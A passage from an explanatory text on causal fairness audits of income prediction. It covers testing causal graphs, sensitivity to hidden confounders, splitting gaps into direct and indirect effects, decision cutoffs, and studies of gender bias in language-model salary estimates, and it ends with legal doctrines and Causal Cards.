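A graph of this kind needs data that follow the same people over time, such as the survey that Ludwig and Brüderl used. Adult does not contain such data. Its source survey, conducted each March, records income for the previous calendar year but marital status at the time of the interview. For someone who married after that year ended but before the interview, an arrow from recorded marital status to recorded income would point from a later event to an earlier one.

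## Whether a graph can be tested and how much hidden causes matter

Experiments and long-running surveys can support individual arrows. An auditor can also check a whole graph against the data by testing the pairs of variables that have no arrow between them. If such a pair also has no hidden common cause, the graph implies that the two variables are independent once the auditor holds the right set of other variables fixed. The six-variable graph from the Carnegie Mellon University notes has 15 pairs of variables and six arrows, which leaves nine pairs to test.

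An arrow adds no such test, because it means only that one variable may affect another. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a graph's testable independences, notes that graphs with fewer arrows usually imply more independences and are easier to refute. A graph that links every pair of variables implies none. The standard fairness model links each of its four groups of variables to the other three, so no independence test between the groups can refute it. The auditor has to defend the model's assumptions about hidden causes in some other way.

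### Testing one missing arrow

The six-variable graph implies that sex and income are independent among people with the same hours and occupation. Ankan and Textor (2022), in *A Simple Unified Approach to Testing High-Dimensional Conditional Independences*, propose a test that suits data made up of categories:

1. Predict each person's sex from hours and occupation, and subtract the prediction from the actual value (1 for a man, 0 for a woman).
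2. Do the same for income.
3. Multiply the two differences for each person. If sex and income are independent, the products should average about zero.

For two variables with two values each, the test statistic is

Q = n × (average product)² ÷ (variance of the products),

where n is the number of people. If the independence holds, Q exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 percent of large samples.

Suppose that half the people in every combination of hours and occupation are men, and that 31 percent of the men and 29 percent of the women have a high income. The difference for sex is then 0.5 or −0.5, and the difference for income is 0.7 or −0.3. The products of the two differences average 0.005 and have a variance of about 0.0525. The graph passes with 1,000 people, where Q is about 0.5, but fails with 10,000, where Q is about 4.8.

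According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), an analyst can discard a model if a test rejects an independence that the model implies. The auditor then needs a replacement, but several changes to the graph would explain the failed test. The table shows whether sex and income are independent under each version of the graph when the auditor holds the listed variables fixed.

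| Graph | Hours, occupation | Hours, education | Hours, occupation, location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add location → income | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add hidden ability that affects occupation and income | No | Yes | No |
| Add sex → income | No | No | No |
| Add hidden ability that affects education, occupation and income | No | No | No |

Further tests can rule out some of the changes. If men and women with the same hours and education have equal incomes, the auditor does not need a direct arrow from sex to income. But the last two rows are identical, so the tests cannot distinguish between those two changes, although only the direct arrow could represent unequal pay for the same work. Tests on other pairs, such as education and income, may help, but a failed test there also has more than one explanation.

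### Why large samples reject almost every graph

Plečko and Bareinboim found that sex is associated with both age and race (p < 0.001 for each), which refutes any graph with no links among the three. Their worked example, *Conditional Independence Tests*, uses census data on 20,000 US government employees, although one caption names the Adult dataset.

The p-value is tiny because the sample is large, but the association with age is small. If the sample has similar numbers of men and women, the reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen woman is older than a randomly chosen man about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent under independence.

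The same happens with the invented two-point difference in high incomes. Q would be about 23 with as many records as Adult has, and about 790 with the 1,664,500 records of ACSIncome for 2018. Few pairs of social variables are exactly independent, so a test on a large enough sample will reject almost any graph that has missing arrows.

An effect size measures how large a violation is, whatever the sample size. In their analysis of Adult, Ankan and Textor use

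effect size = √((test statistic − df) ÷ (n × df)),

where df, the degrees of freedom, is 1 in the example above. They treat two variables as dependent only if the result is over 0.05. The two-point difference gives about 0.02 in both large samples, so the graph would pass.

The cutoff still needs a justification. In this example, 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 percentage points between men and women. Zhang and colleagues counted effects above 5 points as discrimination, so an auditor who used both thresholds could dismiss an arrow whose effect is just below that level. It is better to report the difference in percentage points or dollars and say whether it would change the audit.

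Small samples cause the opposite error. Standard tests for categorical variables sort people into groups with the same values of the fixed variables and compare them within each group. Adult has 41 native countries, 16 levels of education and 14 occupations, which make up to 9,184 groups. In a sample of 1,000 people, most groups are empty or contain one person, so the test will rarely reject independence. When Ankan and Textor ran the PC algorithm with a standard test on 1,000 records from Adult, the graph had almost no edges, even though most pairs of variables were clearly associated. Their own test produced a more connected graph.

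They conclude that any reasonable graph of Adult must have many arrows. Such a graph is hard to refute because it implies few independences, and many of those hold only when the analyst conditions on several variables at once.

Researchers often skip these tests. Ankan and Textor cite a 2020 review that found hundreds of health papers with causal graphs, none of which had tested its graph against its own data.

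### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

If even good graphs fail some tests, an auditor needs to know how many failures are too many. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, answer this by comparing the graph with random alternatives:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences the data reject.
2. Keep the arrows where they are but shuffle the variable names among the nodes, and count again.
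3. Repeat many times, and calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have no more failures than the original.

If the share is above 5 percent, the original graph is not clearly better than one with randomly assigned names, and Eulig and colleagues consider it falsified. They tried the method on three real datasets for which experts largely agree on the graph or engineers know how the system works.

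| Data | Variables | Implied independences that failed | Shuffled graphs that did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 8% | 3% |
| Cloud computing services | 39 | 22% | About 0% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 50% | About 0% |

The accepted graph for cars failed half of its tests but still did far better than chance. Counting failures alone would have meant rejecting all three graphs, since each failed more than the 5 percent of tests expected to fail by chance. The method can also reject graphs. On the protein data, the graphs from two of three discovery algorithms were not clearly better than shuffled ones.

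Some graphs are too symmetrical for this comparison to be informative, because many of their shuffled versions imply the same independences as the original. Eulig and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are equivalent to the original. The six-variable income graph does well on this measure, because only one of the 720 ways to assign its variables to its nodes, the original, implies the original set of independences.

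But beating a random graph is a low standard for an audit. A graph can have most of its arrows right and still lack the arrow from sex to income that the audit is about. The method also cannot distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class.

An auditor whose graph fails its tests can use the results to improve it. Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, describe a procedure that tests every pair of variables for a missing or unnecessary edge and ranks the missing edges by how much they would improve the fit. An expert then chooses the direction of each new edge. In simulations, the procedure outperformed purely automatic discovery when the expert got at least two-thirds of the directions right.

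If the auditor adds arrows until no test fails, passing those tests is no longer evidence for the graph, so the revised graph needs a new test. Eulig and colleagues give a similar warning about discovery algorithms, which often build a graph from the same independences that a later test would check. Holding back part of the data for the new test avoids reusing the same records, but it cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs, because they imply the same independences.

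### Audits over many graphs

Another response is to run the audit on many plausible graphs and see whether the result changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues draw repeated random samples from the data and run a discovery algorithm on each. They list every graph in the resulting equivalence classes, fit equations to each graph and calculate how often a classifier's predictions switch when the protected attribute changes.

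They measure disagreement among the graphs with entropy. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An arrow's entropy is 0 if it appears in every graph, 0.47 if it appears in 90 percent of them, and 1 if it appears in half. The entropy of the collection is the average entropy of all arrows that appear in at least one graph.

An experiment with artificial data shows how much the result depends on the user's assumptions. The data have a protected attribute A and two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and the classifiers receive only the inputs. One is a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives the share of its negative predictions that became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

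| Assumption given to the algorithm | Average share that switched | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–68% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 60% | 50–71% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 19% | 0–64% |
| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.3% | 0–5% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, but one assumption leads to a confident finding of unfairness and another to a confident finding of almost none. At least one of these narrow intervals must therefore be badly wrong. An interval measures only how far the graphs that satisfy an assumption agree with one another, not whether the assumption is true.

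For Adult, Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers without sex as an input and analyzed them in two ways. In one analysis, the discovery algorithm had no background knowledge. In the other, it had to place age, native country, race and sex before all the other variables, with no links among those four.

Without background knowledge, they found no discrimination overall but high uncertainty. The least certain result was the share of positive predictions that became negative when men were changed to women. This share was already high for two of the three classifiers, and its interval was wide for all three. When they added the time ordering, the share rose, the interval narrowed, and they concluded with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

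Entropy, by contrast, rose from 0.50 to 0.67 for the whole graph, and from 0.65 to 0.76 for the part that includes sex and everything it affects. Some caution is warranted with these figures, because the same table lists 29 equivalence classes from 10 runs of an algorithm that returns one class per run, and 10 runs can give at most 10 classes.

The verdict can be more certain even when entropy is higher. The classifiers do not use sex as an input, so changing it can alter a prediction only through inputs that sex affects in the graph. Without an ordering, the algorithm can draw an arrow from marital status or occupation to sex, and changing sex then has no effect on that input. With the ordering, every arrow between sex and a later variable must start at sex. The graphs can differ in which inputs sex affects directly and still all imply that changing it alters the predictions.

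The verdict therefore depended heavily on the ordering. Sex is associated with the inputs in the data, and the ordering required the algorithm to treat any direct link between them as an effect of sex. This is reasonable for occupation and hours, because a person's job cannot change the sex they were born with. It is much less reasonable for marital status, whose association with sex in Adult probably comes mostly from how the records were selected. The algorithm assumes no selection bias, so it cannot represent that explanation.

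The ban on links among the first four variables also conflicts with the data, since women in Adult are younger on average and more often Black than men. A graph can fail a test and still be adequate for a particular calculation, and this failure probably matters little for the verdict because changing someone's sex should not change their age or race.

Valério and colleagues suggest that the data do not support a new restriction if it increases uncertainty, which would make the time ordering on Adult a mistake. But they also observe that an algorithm can be confident about unrealistic arrows, and removing those can raise the average uncertainty. A more useful check would be to repeat the audit with no arrow allowed between sex and marital status. If hours and occupation still caused the predictions to switch, the finding would be much stronger.

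Their results for the COMPAS data on reoffending show another limit of the intervals. With race, age and sex placed first, changing white defendants to Black turned between 27 and 42 percent of negative predictions into predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, the interval ran from 28.8 to 28.8 percent, so it cannot account for errors from a limited test sample, badly fitting equations or hidden causes.

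### Do fairness practices hold across equivalent graphs?

Developers also follow general advice on training fair models, such as whether to leave out sex as an input. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test whether such advice still works when the causal graph changes slightly. They learn a graph from a dataset, list the equivalent versions, fit equations to each and generate artificial data. They then search for two versions in which the same practice has opposite effects. They measure fairness by the equal opportunity difference, which compares how often the model correctly identifies high earners among men and among women.

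On the Adult dataset, the GES algorithm left two edges undirected, one of them between sex and occupation. In the version of the graph with sex → occupation, leaving out inputs other than sex increased the difference by as much as 0.15 or reduced it by as much as 0.13, depending on which ones were left out. In the version with occupation → sex, leaving out inputs always reduced it.

The results for leaving out sex are less clear because the text and the table disagree. The text reports a reduction of 0.13 in one version and an increase of 0.09 in another. The table gives reductions of 0.01 and 0.47 for logistic regression. It shows changes in opposite directions only for the other two model types (for decision trees, an increase and a reduction of 0.06). Two methods that adjust a finished model's predictions were also unreliable. Across 15 combinations of dataset and model type, one worked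 consistently in five and the other in two.

These findings are a good reason to test a practice on more than one dataset. They are weaker evidence that the direction of an arrow affects a classifier. A classifier learns only from records, and two equivalent graphs would generate the same records if their equations were flexible enough to reproduce the real data exactly. Every practice would then have the same effect in both. The differences must therefore come from how the equations were fitted or from random variation in the generated data.

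Two details support this explanation. On average, only 46 percent of the records generated from the GES graphs of Adult were close enough to real ones to pass Monjezi and colleagues' check. Also, for one method of selecting inputs, the difference rose by 0.10 in one dataset and fell by 0.01 in another, although both datasets came from the same graph with different weights.

An auditor who measures only gaps in a model's predictions or errors does not need to choose between equivalent graphs. The direction of an arrow matters much more when an auditor calculates an effect of sex, because reversing sex → occupation removes the causal path from sex through occupation.

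### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Both of these studies assume no hidden common causes. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor drops that assumption and calculates how the result would change if a hidden common cause had a given strength. The auditor can then look for the weakest hidden cause that would overturn the finding and judge whether one that strong is plausible. Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer is an early example of sensitivity analysis.

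Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this idea to the law school data. They start with a graph in which race affects earlier grades and the entrance exam score, and earlier grades also affect the exam score. They build a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the noise terms for grades and exam scores are independent. Then they give the two noise terms a correlation ρ, as could arise if a hidden cause affected both, and calculate how much the predictions change when race changes.

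The auditor cannot determine ρ from the data, so they try a range of values and report the worst result. Kilbertus and colleagues also provide a method for graphs with more variables, where the correlations must be consistent with one another. They found that even with strong hidden causes, counterfactually fair predictors lost less of their fairness than models that used all inputs or all except the protected attribute.

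The same approach works for the direct effect of sex on pay. Suppose that sex affects hours, that both affect pay, and that all the effects are linear. If a hidden cause affects hours and pay, then

true direct effect = measured direct effect + a × ρ × (σ_Y ÷ σ_H),

where a is the effect of being a man on weekly hours, ρ is the correlation between the noise in hours and the noise in pay, and σ_H and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the two noise terms.

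If an audit measures a direct effect of $5,000 in men's favor, with a = 6 hours, σ_H = 10 hours and σ_Y = $30,000, the true effect is $5,000 + $18,000 × ρ. This is zero only if ρ is about −0.28. For ρ to be negative, a hidden cause would have to make people work longer and also lower their pay in ways the model does not capture. Ambition would more plausibly raise both, which would make ρ positive. With ρ = 0.2, the true effect would be $8,600, so the audit would have understated it. The likely sign of ρ can therefore matter as much as its size.

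An auditor can make a similar calculation for the $10,891 direct effect in the census pay example. Suppose the only problem is that work experience is unrecorded, and each year of it raises anyone's pay by $1,000. To explain the whole effect, men would need almost 11 more years of experience than women with the same age, education, occupation and other recorded variables. If each year raised pay by $2,000, they would need about five and a half. Missing experience could easily account for part of the effect but is unlikely to account for all of it. Several missing variables together might, and the calculation does not cover the further error that arises if experience also affects occupation.

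More recent work extends these methods. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), by Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, uses neural networks for sensitivity analysis. Zanna and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Su and colleagues on counterfactual fairness when the graph is imperfect. Valério and colleagues vary only the graph, and Kilbertus and colleagues keep it fixed, so an audit of income data needs to vary both the graph and the strength of hidden causes.

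In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examine three problems besides hidden causes: recorded outcomes that are poor substitutes for what the user wants to predict, selection bias, and an organization's own policies that affect the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates. They reviewed 14 standard fairness datasets and found at least one of these problems in every dataset and all three in about 60 percent. They represent each problem in a causal graph, set a limit on how strong it could be, and calculate the highest and lowest values that a fairness measure could have.

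The range was often too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the least sensitive measure, partly because it uses only the predictions, so errors in the recorded outcomes do not affect it. Predictive parity measures, which compare how often a model's predictions are correct in each group, were the most sensitive.

Selection bias can still make demographic parity uninformative. Adult's training file has 10,771 women, and restoring one missing spouse per couple would raise that to 23,964. Suppose a model predicts high income for 10 percent of the women in the file. If the auditor knows nothing about the missing women, the share for all women could be from 4 to 60 percent. If the auditor can justify assuming that the model would predict high income for between 5 and 20 percent of the missing women, the range narrows to between 7 and 16 percent.

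## What an audit may conclude about a prediction model

Most doubts about causal graphs are about society, such as whether sex affects who marries or who gets which job. Some claims in an audit of a prediction model do not depend on those questions, so the auditor should state each claim separately and check that it has the right kind of evidence.

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The model gives men higher scores on average | Scores for the people on whom the organization will use the model |
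| The model uses the entry for sex | The ability to run the model on altered records |
| Sex affects the scores through marital status or occupation | A causal graph of how sex affects those inputs |
| The model's gap is larger than the recorded gap | Scores and recorded incomes for the same people, plus a graph to compare them path by path |
| The model breaks discrimination law | A legal standard, and facts about how the organization chose and uses the model |
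| Changing the model would help women | Evidence about what would happen after the change |

### Measuring direct use of sex

An auditor who can run the model can measure its direct use of sex without a graph of society. Write f(s, w) for the model's score when the entry for sex is s and the other inputs are w. The auditor scores each record once as a man's and once as a woman's, and calculates

direct use of sex = average of f(1, w) − f(0, w) over all records.

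If an audit changes only the entry for sex and the model's score changes, no hidden common cause can explain the difference. The model uses sex, even if it does so as a stand-in for something missing from its inputs, such as work experience.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also report how many scores rise and how many fall. Some altered records will be unrealistic, such as a female "husband" in the Adult dataset, and the model's scores for them are largely unreliable. The auditor could also change "husband" to "wife", but would then be measuring the combined effect of both changes.

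An auditor who compares only decisions can miss another kind of direct use. Popoola and Sheppard describe a lender that approves a man mainly for his credit score and a woman mainly for her employment history. Both get the loan, but the lender has applied different standards, which they consider illegal under US credit law. If sex is an input to the model, an auditor can look for this by raising the credit score by the same amount in the male and female versions of a record and comparing how much the model's output changes in each.

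### A gap without direct use

In the earlier invented population with a 14-point gap, 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women are married, and married people of either sex are more likely to have a high income. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 43.3 percent of all married people and 11.8 percent of all unmarried people have a high income.

A model that sees only marital status would use those two percentages as its scores. Its direct use of sex is zero for every record. But its average score is higher for men, by

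(0.6 − 0.3) × (43.3 − 11.8) ≈ 9.5 points.

The auditor can be sure that this gap comes through marital status, because that is the model's only input. Calling it an effect of sex requires an assumption about why sex and marital status are associated. If sex affects marital status, the 9.5 points are an indirect effect. If the two are associated only because of how the records were selected, which probably explains most of the association in Adult, the 9.5 points are spurious and sex has no effect on the scores. The dispute about whether marriage raises men's pay does not matter here, since the model responds to marital status either way.

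The size of the gap also depends on whom the model scores. If a bank's male and female clients were equally likely to be married, this model would have no gap. Most wives are missing from Adult, so a gap measured on it is a poor guide to the gap among a bank's clients.

### What the data pass on and what a cutoff adds

Organizations often turn a score into a yes-or-no decision by applying a cutoff. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show that the cutoff can create most of a gap. In their example, a company has hired 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male applicants, and it knows only each applicant's sex. The most accurate score is then 49 percent for every woman and 51 percent for every man. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the company hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

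To separate the two sources, they define a quantity called the margin complement:

margin complement = decision − score,

where the decision is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is the gap in scores (2 points) plus the gap in margin complements (98 points), and each of these has direct, indirect and spurious parts.

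Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that the direct, indirect and spurious effects of sex on a score equal those on the recorded outcome if the standard fairness model holds and the score is the best possible prediction from sex, background variables and mediators. Any effect beyond these in the final classification comes from the cutoff applied to the score.

The invented population shows how much the cutoff can matter. A model that sees both sex and marital status would give married men a score of 45 percent, unmarried men 15 percent, married women 40 percent and unmarried women 10 percent. With marital status as a mediator and men as the baseline, the inherited direct effect is 5 points and the inherited indirect effect is 9 points.

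| Cutoff | Men selected | Women selected | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Added by the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | −5 direct, −9 indirect |
| 42% | 60% | 0% | 60 | 0 | +55 direct, −9 indirect |
| 35% | 60% | 30% | 0 | 30 | −5 direct, +21 indirect |

The model and the data are the same in every row. An auditor who examined only the scores would report a direct effect of 5 points, although the organization's decisions could have a direct effect of 0 or 60. The choice of baseline can also change the split between direct and indirect effects for decisions, though not for scores. At the 42 percent cutoff, using women's marriage rate would give a direct effect of 30 points and an indirect effect of 30.

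Real models are not perfectly accurate, so their scores can have a larger or smaller gap than the recorded outcome. The auditor can add a term for this without needing a graph. For the model that sees only marital status, with a cutoff of 35 percent, the gap in decisions is

30 = 14 (recorded) − 4.5 (change from records to scores) + 20.5 (cutoff).

"Inherited" means that the first 14 points were in the records before anyone built the model, not that they are fair.

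*Mind the Gap* relates this split to business necessity, a defense in US law that lets an employer keep a practice with unequal results if it serves a legitimate need of the job. Plečko and Bareinboim propose two versions of the defense for each type of effect. Under the weak version, scores may reproduce the effect in the recorded outcome, but the cutoff must not change it. The strong version also lets the cutoff widen or narrow the difference. This is a proposal for regulators, and courts would have to decide whether to adopt it.

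One example uses 2018 census data on US government employees. A hypothetical department gives a starting bonus to any new employee whom a model considers more likely than not to earn above $50,000. The direct effect of sex favors men in recorded earnings, and the cutoff adds to it. Investigators send the model back and require that the cutoff add nothing to the direct effect. That requirement is much weaker than a ban on using sex, because it would leave in place the direct effect inherited from the data.

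### Language models that estimate pay

A language model takes text as input rather than a fixed list of variables, and it can infer a person's sex from a name or a pronoun. Researchers who audit these models therefore change such cues and compare the outputs.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions with the same qualifications and past jobs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

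The male and female versions differed in names and pronouns, and also in how they described the applicant, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by swapping the descriptions on 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
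|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The description accounted for the whole measured gap in GPT-4o-mini. In the role of senior expert, the name, title and pronouns significantly affected only Llama, while the description affected all four models. An auditor who compared only the complete versions and attributed the difference to gender would have overstated what the test showed.

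The title can also indicate marital status. Using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the gap significantly only for the older GPT-3.5 model, by about $500. The results for race are harder to interpret because, in a separate check, only 8 percent of the models' answers correctly identified the race in versions meant to represent White applicants. Most of the other answers were that the race could not be determined.

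In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for salary negotiation advice to four newer models, varying the applicant's gender only through first names and matching pronouns. All four models recommended a higher target salary for men. The difference was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also gave higher priority to parental leave and remote work for women, and to stock options for men.

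In both experiments the researchers assigned the cues themselves, so they can claim without a causal graph that the cues changed the outputs of these models with these prompts. Neither experiment measures an indirect effect of sex through education or work history, because both held qualifications fixed. Neither shows a change in anyone's pay, which Born and colleagues note would require following people over time. Their result also concerns what applicants should ask for, which may differ from what a model would predict they earn.

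To measure indirect effects, researchers need résumés in which qualifications vary with sex and race as they do in the population. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used US survey data to generate about 60,800 such résumés for five occupations. They split the effect of sex or race on a language model's résumé score into one part that runs through education and experience and another that runs through name and address. Their conclusions depend on a causal graph and on simplifying assumptions, such as that a first name depends only on gender and age. They also used data only from employed people aged 18 to 44, which could introduce selection bias.

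These studies also use different terms for similar things. Yu and colleagues count the influence of names as an indirect effect through a proxy, although a model that responds to a change of name on an otherwise identical résumé appears to use sex directly. An audit report should therefore state where its graph places the name before it calls any effect direct.

A language model's gap between women and men might also match the gap in society. For comparison, *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) reports the effects of sex on whether people in census data earn less than $50,000 a year. Women are more likely to earn less than this, with a direct effect of 10.4 points (± 1.9) after accounting for age, education, region, hours and type of employer. The indirect and spurious effects are each about half a point or less and not statistically significant. If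 sex had a direct effect of about 10 points on a language model's estimates for the same people and variables, the model would be reproducing the census pattern. A much larger effect would mean that the model had added to it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main doctrines, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct effect, and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious effects, except any that business necessity excuses.

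This mapping gives lawyers and engineers a shared vocabulary, and it fits the structure of a disparate-impact case. As Yu and colleagues explain, the plaintiff first shows a difference in outcomes, and the employer may then defend it as the result of job-related criteria. The plaintiff might be able to answer that defense with a breakdown of the gap by causal path, but not with a single figure for the whole gap.

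Some auditors now attach legal labels to their results. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) fits a logistic regression to the Adult dataset that predicts high income 20.3 percentage points less often for women than for men. It attributes 16.5 points to disparate treatment and 3.9 to disparate impact, with education and occupation as the mediators. Weekly hours and marital status are not among the mediators, so the 16.5 points may include differences that would otherwise be attributed to those two variables. The figure supports a claim about how this model relates sex to income, but it does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

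One reason to doubt that the direct effect measures disparate treatment is that disparate treatment often depends on intent. A developer could leave out sex and choose marital status because it lowers women's scores. The direct effect would be zero, as in the invented example, but deliberately using a proxy to disadvantage women can still be disparate treatment. Conversely, a direct effect on recorded pay may come from unlisted work experience and involve no unequal treatment by the employer.

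Disparate impact also involves a different causal question from an indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 US Supreme Court decision on housing, *Inclusive Communities*, which requires a causal connection between the challenged practice and the disparity. The cause here is the practice, such as a bank's model or its cutoff. In the invented example, lowering the cutoff from 50 to 35 percent creates a 30-point gap, whether sex affects marital status or the two are associated for some other reason. An auditor can therefore often show that a model caused a disparity without knowing why men and women differ in its inputs.

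Some legal scholars, such as Kohler-Hausmann, reject the causal account of discrimination. On their view, dividing a gap more precisely into direct and indirect parts would not make the gap better evidence of discrimination.

Existing rules mostly start from simple comparisons:

- **The four-fifths rule.** This US guideline treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. At the 35 percent cutoff, women's rate is half of men's, so the model would clearly fail.
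- **The EU Pay Transparency Directive.** As Keita and colleagues summarize it, employers must carry out a joint pay assessment if a gender gap of at least 5 percent within a category of workers has no objective, gender-neutral justification.
- **The EU AI Act.** This 2024 law classes systems for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. It sets out a duty for their providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

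None of the three requires a causal graph, although the second calls for a justification that a graph could help an employer examine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination, so workers can still bring such cases themselves.

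### Why a finding does not settle the remedy

Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose score is at least 35 percent and uses the model whose only input is marital status. It approves 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women. An auditor reports an indirect effect through marital status, and the bank responds by removing that input. The model now gives everyone a score of 26 percent, the overall share with a high income, which is below the cutoff. The gap disappears because the bank now approves nobody, including the 30 percent of women it approved before.

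The bank could instead approve enough unmarried women to raise the approval rate for women to 60 percent, but it would have to use sex directly, which could itself be disparate treatment. More lending may also leave borrowers who cannot repay worse off. The audit finding does not determine which response is better.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, show that the problem is general. They consider a college that wants well-prepared students and a diverse student body. For several popular causal definitions of fairness, they prove that a policy satisfying the definition is almost always worse on both counts than some other policy available to the college. "Almost always" is meant in the mathematical sense that a randomly drawn population has zero probability of being an exception. Under one prominent definition, the college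 would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications, which puts it in a similar position to the bank that removes its only input.

The result assumes that people judge an admissions policy by which students it admits. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to influence a decision could accept a worse-prepared and less diverse class to avoid that. The result also concerns fairness definitions enforced as constraints on decisions. An auditor can still measure the same effects, and *Mind the Gap* treats detecting bias, making fair predictions and making fair decisions as three separate tasks. Still, the result is a strong reason not to turn a measure of bias automatically into a constraint on decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest including a goal such as diversity directly in what the college tries to maximize.

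An organization that does decide to remove an effect must still choose which paths to keep. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, offer a method for stories that language models write about invented people, such as job applicants with a stated salary. The method works in three steps:

1. It learns from survey data how the attributes relate, and takes a causal graph from a library or from another language model.
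2. It adjusts the data to remove the effects that the user has rejected.
3. It draws a record from the adjusted data and has the language model write a story around it.

When the user rejected every effect, the remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons, across four language models and five outcomes. When the user allowed paths through education, a salary gap remained, as intended. A remaining gap can therefore result from the user's choice or from a failure of the method.

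A user who permits one variable may have to permit others. Okanović and colleagues can guarantee that the permitted effect is identifiable if the user also permits every variable that sex affects and that directly causes a permitted variable. For example, a user who permits paths through occupation should also permit education if sex affects education and education directly affects occupation. The effect may still be identifiable if the user permits occupation alone, but only under stronger assumptions. The method also needs a believable graph and representative survey data, so all the earlier disputes about the arrows apply to it.

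### Causal Cards

The conditions attached to a finding are easily lost when an auditor passes it to managers or regulators. Zanna and colleagues propose recording them in a Causal Card, a short document with six fields. They filled one in for the Adult dataset, using the graphs from their three discovery algorithms.

| Field | Entry for Adult, in brief |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has an identifiable causal path to income; an illustration only, with no real-world use |
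| Causal representation | Three graphs learned from the same variables, for comparison and not as equally valid accounts |
| Assumptions and omissions | Only fully directed paths count; the data have no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schools and jobs |
| Stability and contestability | The paths from sex and race differ between the graphs; occupation and marital status are open to several interpretations |
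| Epistemic status | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Governance response | Do not assert or deny a discriminatory path on the basis of any one graph |

The status applies to a single claim, not a whole graph, so one audit may need several cards. For example, a claim about the model's direct use of sex could count as stable if the result held across repeated tests, while a claim about the path through marital status remained unresolved. Zanna and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "stable." They also keep the last field separate because an organization may have to act before the evidence is settled. Uncertainty can be a reason for extra caution if the possible harm is serious.

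The completed card lists social processes that Adult does not measure, but it does not mention the wives missing from the dataset, whose absence probably distorts every path through marital status. An audit team can record only the problems it knows about, so people outside the team need a chance to add to the card. Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards well.

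The auditor may report on the card that one of the three graphs had no directed path from race to income. The card should keep this finding separate from the stronger claim that race has no effect on income. That claim would also require that the algorithm had not missed an arrow, that no unmeasured process linked race to income, and that the selection of records had not hidden a link. Even if all of these conditions held for recorded income, a model trained on the same data could still use race, and the auditor would have to test the model to find out whether it does.
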